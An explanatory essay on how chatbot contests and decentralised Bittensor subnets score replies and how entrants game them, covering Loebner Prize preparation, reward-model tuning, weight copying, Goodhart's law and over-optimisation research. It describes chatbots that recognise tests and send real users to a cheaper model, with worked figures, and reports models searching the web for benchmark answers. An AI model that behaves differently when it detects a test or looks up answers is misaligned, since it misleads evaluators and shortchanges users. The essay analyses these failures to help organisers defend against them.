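The Loebner Prize, which began in 1991, was an annual contest in which judges chatted with chatbots and people and ranked them by how human they seemed. Only four chatbots could enter the final, so the organisers chose them by asking every entry a fixed list of questions. In 2010, an answer earned 1 point if it was correct and human-like, 0.5 if it was partly so, and 0 otherwise. Before the 2011 contest, the organisers published the 2010 questions on the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* page and said the new ones would be similar.

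| 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|
| Which is larger, a pineapple or a pine tree? | Which is larger, an ant or an anteater? |
| What would I do with a knife? | What would I do with a screwdriver? |
| What number comes after twelve? | What letter comes after T? |
| How many letters are in the alphabet? | How many letters are in the word 'banana'? |

The organisers used the point scale to remove the four weakest of the 13 entries. Twelve staff and students then voted on the other nine chatbots' answers, and Rosette, a chatbot by Bruce Wilcox, came first.

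In a forum post after the contest, Wilcox wrote that Rosette had been programmed only with its name and how to pass the selection round, where it got about 16 of the 20 questions right. Wilcox spent the next few months turning it into a chatbot, and it won the final in October. The selection round therefore tested a very different program from the one the judges saw, much as Llama 4's leaderboard score came from a version that Meta didn't release.

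*Winning the Loebner's* (Wilcox, 2014) describes a "weird schism" between qualifying for the contest and conversing with a judge. The selection questions were mostly about the time, the use of tools, the letters in a word, or something the questioner had mentioned earlier. Told that Tom is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Jim, one of Wilcox's chatbots could say which of two people was shorter. It needed only three rules, which split the statement into facts, looked up the two names and reversed "taller" where necessary. A rule that counts words would answer "How many words are in this question?", but it wouldn't help the chatbot talk to a judge about a holiday.

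According to Wilcox, Cleverbot was very good at short, aimless chat, for which it drew on 50 million stored lines from users, but it hadn't qualified since 2010. Wilcox's own chatbots qualified in first place every year except 2013, when the organisers switched without warning to questions that might come up in a conversation. Wilcox had entered an unfinished program, Rose, which was built for the usual questions and had only about a fifth of its eventual rules. It came fourth and barely qualified for the final. This is a competitor's account, but most of it is about how Wilcox's own programs worked, and it is hardly flattering.

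*AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) gives every answer from a later selection round, in which 11 chatbots were each asked 20 questions worth up to 2 points each. Eight chatbots correctly counted the letters in "abracadabra". None could give the third angle of a triangle whose other angles are 90 and 30 degrees, although the arithmetic is trivial for a computer. Developers had probably prepared for letter counting, which had come up in earlier years. One chatbot, Aidan, answered "26 letters" for "abracadabra", the correct answer to the 2010 question about the alphabet.

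Evasive replies could also score well. Asked who said "I have a dream", Aidan named Martin Luther King and got 2 points. Tutor, the top-ranked chatbot, got the same 2 points for "Sorry, I'm not sure who", while another chatbot, Momo, got 1 for "I don't know who." Tutor also replied that it had no idea "where" to look for love, which earned 2 points, and that it couldn't remember "when" one might need to count a wheel's rotations, which earned 0. An apology that repeats the question word fits many questions, and a person might well say it. Five of Tutor's replies began with "Sorry" and together earned 7 of its 27 points. It finished 2 points ahead of the runner-up.

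### How the text-prompting subnet asked, scored and paid

The Loebner Prize organisers had the entrants' programs, but the testers on Bittensor's text-prompting subnet had only a network connection to each entrant. Bittensor calls the entrants miners and the participants who question and score them validators. There are many validators, so no single organiser runs the test.

Bittensor's *Code Walkthrough of Text Prompting Subnet* explains the design that preceded a major revision in January 2024. A validator worked through these steps:

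1. It took some random lines from a large collection of web text and asked a group of entrants to summarise them.
2. It scored the summaries and asked a second group to write a question about the best one.
3. It scored the questions and asked a third group to answer the best one.
4. It repeated the question and answer steps with new groups until it had sent nine prompts.

The validator put every reply through three kinds of function. Reward functions, which included several trained scorers, each returned a number, and the validator added these numbers using weights that summed to one. Yes-or-no filters returned 1 or 0, for example 0 for sexual content. Penalties reduced the reward for faults such as matching forbidden content. If R stands for a reward function's output, w for its weight, M for a filter and P for a penalty factor, then

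reward = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …) × M₁ × M₂ × … × P₁ × P₂ × …

One entrant later published an account of competing on the subnet that gives a version with two trained scorers, called RLHF and DPO:

0.6 × RLHF + 0.4 × DPO × diversity × relevance × content filter

According to Bittensor's documentation, a filter that returns 0 reduces the whole reward to 0, so the formula needs brackets around its first two terms. Without them, the last three factors would multiply only the DPO score, and an obscene reply with an RLHF score of 0.9 would still earn 0.54.

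The validator then updated each entrant's running score with a moving average:

new score = α × latest reward + (1 − α) × old score

A small α makes the score steadier, but it also lets an entrant who switches to a worse model keep a good score for a while.

Validators turned these scores into weights and sent them to Bittensor's blockchain, a shared public record, where the Yuma Consensus procedure converted them into payments. Lui and Sun (2025) explain in *Bittensor Protocol* that the procedure gives each validator influence in proportion to its stake, the amount of Bittensor's currency committed to it. For each entrant, it lowers any weight above the validators' stake-weighted median to that median. If the median for an entrant is 0.02 and a friendly validator gives it 0.10, only 0.02 counts. Entrants then share 41% of the newly issued currency in proportion to their combined weights.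 Another 41% goes to the validators, who earn more when they agree with the majority, and 18% goes to the subnet's creator.

### Tuning for a public scorer

The subnet's entrants could study the test in detail. An early version of the validators' software uploaded questions, replies and scores to a public website by default, according to its instructions (OpenTensor Foundation, *Open Validators*, 2023). The software also came with scripts for turning this material into training data for entrants.

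The RLHF score came from a reward model that anyone could download. The entrant who published the formula had noticed that this model gave higher scores to a certain tone and wording, even where the answer wasn't objectively better. They took 1,000 of the validators' prompts from the logs and collected many small, ready-made chatbots. They planned to find one that the reward model already scored highly, then train it further on the replies marked as preferred in the reward model's own training data.

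None of this broke a rule, and it may have improved the replies, since the reward model was trained on human preferences. But the entrant knew the test and the scorer, and was choosing a chatbot for its score. Keeping the test questions secret would have helped little, as with the constant reply in ConvAI2.

### The redesign of January 2024

Opentensor (2024), the organisation behind the official code, released a new version of the subnet on 22 January 2024. *Validation*, a design document for it, says that using language models to score replies "is often exploited" and sets out a replacement. The validator fetches material from Wikipedia, the programming site Stack Overflow or a program that generates mathematics problems, and uses it to produce a clear question and a reference answer. A language model then rewords the question in the persona of a random user, and the entrants see only the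 reworded version. Their reward depends on how closely their replies match the reference answer in wording and meaning.

Entrants could no longer tune their chatbots to a downloadable reward model. But the new score, like others based on reference replies, would penalise a reply for differing from the reference even if it was better. The references also came from an automatic process instead of a person. Bittensor's *Walkthrough of Example Subnet*, which describes the same design, says entrants must match the reference's tone and style. An entrant could therefore gain by finding the same Wikipedia page as the validator and imitating the validator's language model.

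Rewording stops entrants from finding an answer by searching for the exact question or matching it against a simple table of prepared answers. *Validation* compares rewording to a hash function, a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse. This overstates the protection, because a chatbot has to recover the original question to answer it. A capable language model can do this and then look up the source, as the documentation expects entrants to do, so rewording does not stop a good search program.

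*Validation* also requires tests to look like requests from real users, because entrants should answer users even when they earn nothing for it. If entrants can recognise a test, they can save money by ignoring users or sending them to a cheaper chatbot.

Suppose an entrant has an expensive chatbot of quality q₁ and a cheap one of quality q₂. A detector recognises a share h of the tests but also mistakes a share u of users' messages for tests. If everything that looks like a test goes to the expensive chatbot, the test overstates the quality that users get by

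(h − u) × (q₁ − q₂)

Suppose an entrant's chatbot gives replies of quality 0.36 when its detector flags a message as a test, and 0.14 otherwise. If the detector catches 95% of tests and wrongly flags 10% of users' messages, the chatbot scores about 0.35 on the test, while users get replies with an average quality of about 0.16. The gap disappears only when the detector flags tests and users' messages at the same rate (h = u), which is no better than guessing.

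The redesign probably didn't achieve this. All its questions came from a few sources and were written by a language model in the voice of an imagined user. Real users also paste in half-finished emails, change the subject and ask about things that aren't on Wikipedia. Macrocosmos, the company that later took over the subnet, announced that it was adding real users' queries to the scoring to keep entrants from over-fitting to "the rigidity of synthetic prompts". An entrant can't treat tests and users differently if the users' messages are the tests. However, a real query comes without a reference answer, so the validator has to produce one or score the reply in some other way.

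### Other companies' models

The redesign did not stop entrants from passing questions to another company's model. The official code included a ready-made entrant program for OpenAI's models, along with one for running a downloadable model. Someone could join the contest with an OpenAI account and a few lines of settings.

This was not cheating, and a user who just wants a good answer may not care who produced it. But an organiser who wants to reward people for building better chatbots is paying a reseller instead. The ranking also becomes hard to interpret. If five entrants use the same model, the differences in their ranking come from their instructions to it, their speed and luck.

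Chatbots with internet access can also look up test answers. Hamin and Edelman report that the company Scale AI caught models searching the web for the answers to benchmark questions. The models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, the website that hosted many of the benchmarks. An organiser who only receives replies over a network can't block a website or see that the chatbot visited it.

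### Copying between participants

Entrants who keep their models on their own machines are safe from the wholesale copying that occurred on the Dippy subnet, where anyone could download a rival's entry. But the text-prompting subnet's logs contained other entrants' replies and scores, which a rival could use as training examples. One developer could also run the same model under several names. *Validating Guide*, written for another Bittensor subnet, describes a penalty for entrants whose outputs look identical. A developer can avoid such a penalty by making each copy word its replies slightly differently.

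Validators also had reason to copy, because questioning and scoring chatbots costs money and the other validators' weights were public. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper by Opentensor, reports that some validators skipped the evaluation, submitted other validators' scores and earned as much as honest validators or more. Yuma Consensus pays validators for agreeing with the majority, and copying the latest consensus is a reliable way to do that. Entrants' payments then depend on far fewer real tests than if every validator ran its own.

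The paper's remedy is commit-reveal. Each validator first submits a scrambled version of its weights, which nobody can read or later alter, and reveals the weights only after a delay. Until then, a copier has to use old weights. In the paper's model, the consensus switches at random between two states each round, and a copier who is out of date loses at least ε. Old weights are wrong half the time, so a copier loses an average of ε/2 per round. Honest evaluation therefore pays only if it costs less than ε/2. If the ranking of entrants hardly changes from round to round, ε is tiny and copying remains attractive.

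The proof also applies only where the true quality of the work eventually becomes known, as with weather forecasts. The paper lists summaries of texts among the tasks where this doesn't happen, and the same is true of most conversation. For these tasks, the paper proposes peer prediction, which rewards validators according to how their reports relate to one another.

### Whether payment followed performance

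Lui and Sun analysed payments across all 64 Bittensor subnets, using daily records from March 2023 to February 2025. They calculated correlations separately for each subnet. Entrants' rewards had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.30 with their performance, but 0.50 to 0.80 with their stake. A correlation of 0.30 means performance accounts for about 9% of the variation in rewards.

The study measured performance by a "trust" score that itself came from the validators, so it can't show whether the best chatbots earned the most. Stake may also partly result from success, because entrants who earn a lot can leave their earnings in the network. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI project. Their figures cover all kinds of subnets, not just those that score text, and Bittensor changed how it values subnets the day after their data ends.

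Their figures on who controls the scores are easier to interpret. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of participants held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of participants together held a majority of the stake. A majority is enough to determine a stake-weighted median, so a few wealthy validators on such a subnet can decide which entrants get paid.

Even honest validators need a score that tracks the quality of replies. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests a combined score for setting payments to people who run language models for others, and compares it with a separate measure of quality on 2,000 answers and summaries.

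| Score | Correlation with the quality measure |
|---|---|
| Combined score, default weights | 0.51 |
| Best single evaluator | 0.75 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.73 |
| Length, format and repetition | 0.47 |
| Agreement between evaluators | −0.38 |
| Fit between question and answer | −0.44 |

A payment rule based on this measure of fit between question and answer would on average have paid more for worse replies. The problem came from the question-answering task, since the correlation was weakly positive for summaries. After the researchers removed the unreliable parts and adjusted the remaining weights, the combined score matched or beat the best single evaluator. The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper leaves out basic details, and its description of the set-up still contains an instruction to fill in the models.

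A quarter of the default weight goes to the general reputation and cost-efficiency of the model behind a reply, regardless of the reply itself. This is risky when the model runs on someone else's machine, because an entrant could claim to run a highly ranked model, use a cheaper one and still be paid partly for the claimed model's reputation.

### Guessing who wrote the reply

Macrocosmos tried to do without a scoring formula altogether. Macrocosmos' *SN1, Apex* argues that the more complex a subnet's scoring is, the more likely people are to exploit it. Quinque, Brady and Cruz (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Mining on Decentralized Networks*, describe the replacement that the company used on the former text-prompting subnet. In each round, either an entrant or a validator answers a question, with equal probability, and N other entrants guess which it was. If c of them guess correctly,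 each of those gets 1/N of a point and the writer gets

1 − c/N

If seven of ten guessers are right, the writer gets 0.3 points and each of those seven gets 0.1. If a validator wrote the reply, nobody gets the writer's share.

Entrants do best if their replies are indistinguishable from the validator's. Validators get more time and better tools, in the hope that entrants will find faster ways of producing equally good answers. But a reply that is noticeably better than the validator's reveals that an entrant wrote it, just as a worse one does, so the game rewards resemblance rather than quality.

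Entrants could also collude by telling each other which replies they wrote. If half of them do so and none of that half wrote a particular reply, the probability that it came from a validator rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Quinque and colleagues calculate that this would help the colluders but help everyone else even more, so members would have a reason to leave the group. Their model covers only this way of colluding.

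### Submitting code or weights

The subnet has since stopped ranking chatbots. In December 2025, The TAO Daily reported the launch of new contests there for writing efficient code. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Apex* now describes the subnet as "not a chatbot". Entrants submit source code, model weights or both, and the organiser runs every submission in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with the same inputs and computing limits. Current tasks include compressing data and playing Battleship.

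ConvAI2 had used the same safeguard for chatbots in 2018, when its organisers ran the teams' code themselves. If the sandbox has no internet connection, a chatbot can't pass questions to another company or look up answers during the test. The organiser can also give users the exact program it tested, so a developer can't secretly replace it with a cheaper one.

A program can still contain prepared answers. The 2011 Loebner organisers tested entries on their own PC, which did not stop Rosette's preparation for the selection round. Oro Agents' *How We Stop Miners from Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* reports that entrants to a present-day contest for shopping programs submitted code with built-in answers. The organisers tested the programs on hidden problems and used a language model to check for real reasoning. They say they caught such entries during the contest, and that programs that did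 well in qualifying also did well on the hidden problems.

An organiser can search source code for a list of answers, but memorised answers are much harder to find in a neural network's weights, which are just numbers. A submitted chatbot can still behave differently when a message looks like a test. The sandbox makes this easier to investigate but does not prevent it. The organiser can send the same program any number of test messages and real users' messages and compare the replies.

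Submission makes copying easier, especially if the organiser publishes the entries. The Apex contests publish each entrant's code a day after evaluation so that others can build on it. To discourage plain copies, Apex pays a new entry only if it beats the leader's score by at least 1%, according to Macrocosmos' *Apex Support and FAQs*. As with Dippy's time penalty, a copy that somebody has improved just enough to clear the threshold can still win, and in Apex it takes the whole reward.

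The main drawback of the safeguard is that some developers won't take part. A company whose model is its most valuable secret has good reason not to give the weights to a contest organiser, and the largest models need more computing power than most organisers have. An organiser who wants to include such models has to accept replies over a network and make the tests as hard as possible to distinguish from real users' messages.

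## When competition on a fixed score improves chatbots and when it only raises scores

An organiser who runs every entry in a sandbox knows which program wrote the replies, but not whether its developer tried to improve the conversation or only to raise the score. The same prize can encourage both, and which one it mostly encourages depends on how the score misjudges replies, how hard entrants try to maximise it, and how much they gain from a trick compared with honest work.

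### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error in the measure. If

score = quality + error

then the chatbot with the highest score probably has high quality, but it probably also has a favourable error, so it is usually not quite as good as it looks. The error can be luck with the contexts, as when a developer picks the best of many variants. It can also be a lasting quirk of the scoring function, such as a weakness for a certain tone, and testing on new contexts doesn't remove that.

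This form affects every imperfect measure, but it is the mildest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows the typical size of the error can lower their expectations to match. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, expected quality still rises with the score. Competition then improves chatbots, though their quality rises less than their scores do.

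Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary replies fails for unusual ones. Suppose that in a reward model's training data, the longer of two replies is always the better one. The model learns that longer is better, and a chatbot trained on its scores then writes replies far longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues report seeing chatbots give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

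The relationship can also change with the situation. In *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, Gao, Galley and Li (2018) point out that many turns per session are a good sign in a social chatbot but a bad one in a chatbot that answers questions or arranges meetings. Microsoft's XiaoIce is a social chatbot that also has more than 230 skills, mostly for questions and tasks. These skills can shorten conversations at first, but Gao, Galley and Li believe they strengthen the user's attachment over time. A contest scored on the length of single sessions would have discouraged XiaoIce's developers from adding them.

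Causal Goodhart comes from mistaking a sign of quality for a cause of it. If informative replies tend to be long, length predicts quality, but padding a reply doesn't make it more informative. Similarly, rewarding questions may not improve replies if people like the attentiveness that often comes with questions rather than the questions themselves.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone whose aims differ from those of the measure's designer exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras for the money. Entrant A, who answers "You" to everything, does much the same. Padding is causal Goodhart if a developer mistakes length for quality, and adversarial if an entrant pads to win the prize. An honest developer will stop when users complain, but the entrant has no reason to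 stop as long as padding helps them win.

The damage from competing on a fixed score depends on the scoring function's largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur, determines which form applies. A scorer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its safety in a contest, where entrants search for the rare large errors.

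### Scores that cannot mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a stand-in for the real goal is completely safe to pursue. Write S for the score and Q for the target quality. The two are "hackable" if there are any two possible chatbots x and y with

S(x) < S(y) and Q(x) > Q(y)

If there is no such pair, raising the score can never lower the quality.

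One of their examples is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it can never get a higher reward by cleaning fewer rooms. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because a robot that cleans just that room gets a higher reward than one that cleans the other two.

Chatbots are harder to handle than this robot because they can choose between replies at random. Suppose a context has three possible replies, and the scoring function ranks them correctly but scores the second-best too high.

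| Chatbot | Target quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the good reply | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the middling reply | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Always gives the bad reply | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the good reply 65% of the time, otherwise the bad one | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The middling chatbot outscores the mixed one, although the mixed one is better on average. The function therefore fails the test even though it ranks all individual replies correctly. Skalse and colleagues prove that such failures are nearly unavoidable. Once all random mixtures are possible, a score is unhackable only if it ranks every chatbot exactly as the target quality does, or if it gives them all the same score. This holds even when only high-scoring chatbots are considered.

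For a finite list of chatbots, however, they prove that there is a safe score that neither ranks them exactly as the target quality does nor rates them all equally. A contest has a finite list of entries, but the organiser has to choose the score before seeing them.

The result gives limited cause for alarm, because "hackable" means only that a bad exchange exists somewhere. An entrant might never find it, and it might reduce quality only slightly. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and mention an earlier experiment in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed rewards in nine settings. Training on those rewards led to reward hacking in five of them.

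Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to practice. They call a score a reasonable stand-in if it correlates with the goal in the behaviour of some ordinary system. Hacking has occurred if the system that maximises the score ends up worse than the ordinary one:

Q(optimised chatbot) < Q(ordinary chatbot)

ADEM fits this definition well. Its scores correlated with people's ratings of ordinary replies, but people disliked the tweets it scored highest. The definition doesn't cover milder gaming, in which the score rises but the quality doesn't change.

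### The over-optimisation law

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as a developer pushes a score higher. Using human judgement would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true quality. They used this model to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, then used the labels to train and check smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot for a small model's score and tracked how the large model's score changed.

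One of their methods was best-of-n, in which the chatbot writes n replies and the small model picks the one it scores highest. Chai's app did this with four replies. To compare values of n, the researchers measured how far selection had moved the chatbot from its usual behaviour. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Jaques and colleagues had used as a penalty. It averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply has become, so it is zero if nothing has changed.

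For best-of-n, nobody has to measure it. A reply that outscores a share u of the chatbot's usual replies becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, and averaging the logarithm gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16, this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84. Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d, which here is about 1.35. They found that the true quality, measured from the chatbot's starting point, closely followed

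R = d(α − βd)

The constant α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β how quickly the scorer's errors offset that rise. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Replies to choose from (n) | KL | d | True quality R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
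| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 replies is hardly better here than choosing from four. An organiser couldn't detect this from the small model's score, because in the experiments the score kept rising after the true quality had begun to fall. Scores alone therefore can't show whether the entrants' replies are still improving or have started to get worse.

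The researchers had worked out the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. For reinforcement learning, the formula is slightly different:

R = d(α − β ln d)

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise chatbots against them further before quality fell. More training data helped too, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than guessing. A larger chatbot gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

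The main weakness is that a large reward model stands in for human judgement. It may share errors with the small reward models, and it can't be used to find where its scores differ from people's judgements. Gao and colleagues also thought their GPT-3-series chatbots were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that the law might fail for stronger ones. The general pattern has held up better than feared. In 2026, a chatbot trained on a repaired reward model still showed the same rise and fall on a separate test.

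Later work has also changed the advice on how to stay near the peak. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence helped no more than stopping training early. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty can guarantee some real improvement if the score correlates with the goal in ordinary behaviour, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. But they recommend a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, which averages the likelihood ratios instead of their logarithms and subtracts 1. If a chatbot now always gives a reply that it used to give once in 1,000 times, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9, and the chi-squared divergence is 999, so the penalty for a constant reply is far larger. In their tests, which included training a language model on a reward model, this kind of penalty prevented hacking better than the usual one.

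### Where entrants put their effort

Such a penalty is useful to a developer who wants a better chatbot, but an entrant who wants the prize will leave it out if the score rises faster without it. An organiser therefore has to consider how the contest rewards work that improves the chatbot and work that only raises the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan, among others, have studied how a decision-maker can encourage real improvement instead of superficial gaming.

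Suppose entrant A has 10 units of effort to spend. A unit of real work adds 1 point to the chatbot's quality and 1 point to its score. A unit of gaming adds 3 points to the score and nothing to the quality. If gaming is unlimited, A gets the highest score by spending all 10 units on it, which adds 30 points without improving the chatbot. A rival who spends all 10 units on real work gains only 10 points, so even an honest entrant has a strong incentive to game the score.

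Now suppose the trick can add at most 6 points. A spends 2 units on it and the other 8 on real work, where they add more to the score. The score rises by 14 points and the quality by 8.

The limit also affects the ranking. In the next table, entrant A starts with a quality of 20 points and has 10 units of effort. B starts with 28 points but has only 5 units.

| | A's quality | A's score | B's quality | B's score | Winner |
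|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, both use the trick | 20 | 50 | 28 | 43 | A |
| Limit of 6 points, only A knows the trick | 28 | 34 | 33 | 33 | A |
| Limit of 6 points, both use the trick | 28 | 34 | 31 | 37 | B |
| The trick doesn't work | 30 | 30 | 33 | 33 | B |

Without a limit, the worse chatbot wins because its developer can put more effort into gaming. With the limit, it still wins as long as B hasn't discovered the trick. Once both use it, each score is exactly 6 points above the quality, and the ranking is right again. An organiser who can't remove a limited trick may therefore do best to tell everybody about it, though each developer will still put 2 units of effort into the trick instead of the chatbot.

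The example assumes that points from gaming and points from real work add up, as they might if a chatbot ended every good reply with an unnecessary question. A constant reply works differently because it replaces the chatbot's own replies. If every ConvAI2 team had submitted the constant reply, they would all have tied on F1, however good their own chatbots were.

### Leaderboards as games

Entrants also react to each other, and a ranking rewards being ahead of a rival rather than scoring points. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model this as a game in which the organiser announces how the test will work, and each developer then decides how much to prepare in ways that help only on that test. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change alone.

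If the competition has an equilibrium, where no developer would gain by changing its own strategy alone, the ranking provably follows the models' real ability. But current leaderboards generally have none. Suppose A's chatbot deserves 50 points and B's 49, first place is worth $500 more than second, each point of gaming costs $100, and ties go to A. If neither games the score, B can take first place by buying 2 points for $200. A can then buy 1 point and win the tie, B can buy another, and the bidding continues. B won't spend more than $500, so A can secure first place with 4 points, and B gives up. But then A is wasting $400 and would rather stop too, so neither is gaming the score and the cycle starts again.

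Their remedy is tune-before-test, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025. The organiser gives every model the same extra training on material for the test, then scores it. This training already provides most of what a developer could gain by preparing for the test, so each further point costs much more. If a point cost $300 in the example, B would have to pay $600 for a prize of $500. Neither developer would pay for extra points, and the better chatbot would win.

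In one case study, after the organiser had trained the models for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. The models came from one family and ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so their order was probably fairly secure before this training. Developers of closely matched models on a real leaderboard might need far fewer steps.

Tune-before-test requires the model's weights, which many companies won't hand over, and enough computing power to train every entry. It also ranks retrained versions of the chatbots that no user will talk to. It works only if the better chatbot scores higher after both have had the same preparation. Training every chatbot to raise its F1 would make the contest fairer, but the winner might be the one that had learned the highest-scoring string of common words.

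*Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of French and English language models, includes a similar game about training on test data. A developer gains by doing this more than the average developer does, but it can weaken the developer's model in other ways and may be noticed. If the gain is too small to make up for the loss in general ability, nobody does it, whatever the risk of detection. For other values of the gain and the losses, all developers do it to the same extent, so none gains an advantage and all face the loss in ability and the risk of detection.

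### Capping what a trick can earn

Capping is the simplest defence where the score adds up separate features. An organiser can stop counting questions after the first one in a reply, or give no credit for words beyond the sixtieth. In the effort example, a cap on the trick moves 8 of A's 10 units back to real work, and a cap of zero moves all 10.

But an organiser can only cap the points from an exploit they know about, and with a neural scorer they can't separate out the points gained by copying the context. A cap also hurts honest entrants. If a user asks for a full travel plan, a good reply needs more than 60 words, but the chatbot gets no points for the extra length. Entrants may also treat the cap as a target and end every reply with exactly one question.

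The organiser could also split the prize money in proportion to the scores instead of paying only the winner. A few points gained by a trick would then earn much less, but the reward for building the best chatbot would also shrink.

### Hiding or changing the test

Hiding the test conversations prevents entrants from preparing for particular questions. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, shows that it can also broaden what developers work on. If an organiser publishes a fixed set of tasks, a developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the organiser draws the tasks at random from a secret pool, the developer has to prepare for everything that might be in it. That can include abilities the organiser never thought of, as long as the developer believes they might come up.

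The effect wears off as developers see more tasks. In the simplest version of the model, the organiser reveals k tasks in each round out of F possible ones, and after t rounds the upper limit on the harm to users is proportional to

kt / (kt + F)

Smaller tests leak less but are noisier, because the standard error of a score is about σ/√k. With 1,000 possible tasks, the choice looks like this:

| Tasks per round | Standard error | Harm limit after 10 rounds | Harm limit after 100 rounds |
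|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32σ | 9% of maximum | 50% of maximum |
| 50 | 0.14σ | 33% of maximum | 83% of maximum |

Truong and colleagues find that the organiser has to keep adding kinds of tasks that were missing from the pool. Drawing new tasks from the same pool doesn't solve the problem, because developers gradually learn what it contains.

The model assumes that a chatbot with a better result on a task is better at that task, so it covers neglected abilities but not tricks that fool the scoring function. In ConvAI2, keeping a set of conversations secret did not stop a single reply, repeated every time, from scoring well.

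To stop such tricks, the organiser would have to hide the scoring function itself. Honest entrants would then have to guess what it rewards, and the scores would still reveal information about it. Outsiders couldn't check whether the function is any good, and entrants would have to trust the organiser not to favour anyone. Some entrants may also guess the function correctly, since most organisers choose from the same few judges and reward models.

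Changing the function works against tricks that entrants have already found. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for a developer who collects fresh human judgements during training and builds a new reward model from them each time. If the training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, their formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd to the final quality, and going from two to four adds the same amount again, so each further gain of this size takes twice as many new reward models as the one before. These figures are calculated from the law, not measured in an experiment, and they assume that every new model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. Adding new reward models also doesn't protect against regressional Goodhart, because each new model has errors of its own.

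Changing a contest's scoring function also makes scores from different rounds incomparable, so the organiser can't easily show that chatbots have improved since last year. A sudden change can also penalise the wrong people, as when the Loebner Prize's new questions nearly kept Wilcox out of the 2013 final. An organiser can avoid this by announcing in advance when the function will change, without saying what the new one will be.

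### Leaving the final decision to people

ConvAI2 used automatic scores only to choose the finalists, and people decided who won. This limits how much gaming can help, even if the trick can raise scores indefinitely. Suppose entrants A and B from the effort example need 34 points to reach the final, where people will judge only quality. Each does just enough gaming to qualify and spends the rest of its effort on improving the chatbot, because a higher score wouldn't help in the final. A spends 2 units of effort on gaming and 8 on real work, while B spends half a unit on gaming and 4.5 on real work. A reaches the final with a quality of 28 and B with 32.5, so B wins if the judges are accurate.

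This works best with a fixed pass mark. If the organiser admits the top seven instead, the score needed for a place rises when other entrants use the trick. Entrants then compete to raise their scores as before, but for seventh place rather than first. A pass mark avoids this, but the organiser can't predict how many finalists the judges will have to assess.

Either way, the judges never talk to a good chatbot that scores low. The organiser could admit a few rejected entries at random. This would require some extra conversations, but it would show how many good chatbots the filter rejects, which the ConvAI2 organisers never learned.

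Judging the finalists well is also hard. According to Mehri and colleagues, trained experts usually agree with each other more than casual online workers do, but they are harder to recruit, and even the phrasing of a question can affect how well a study detects differences. Human judges are harder to fool with nonsense than a scoring function is, but entrants can still tailor replies to please them, as Meta may have done with the long, emoticon-filled replies of its experimental Llama 4 version.

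Mehri and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Su and colleagues in 2016, that combines automatic and human scoring and requests a human rating only when the automatic scorer's confidence is low. This saves a lot of work on ordinary replies. In a contest, however, the most effective tricks get a high score with high confidence, so they would miss human review. An organiser would also need to have people rate some of the highest-scoring replies, however high the scorer's confidence.

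Ratings from the final can also show whether the score still tracks quality, which the organiser should check separately for each part of the score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market of developers, customers and investors. In the simulation, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction changed differently from test to test, and a single overall figure hid this. The simulation is meant to suggest hypotheses, not to establish how real markets behave.

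### The case for an imperfect public score

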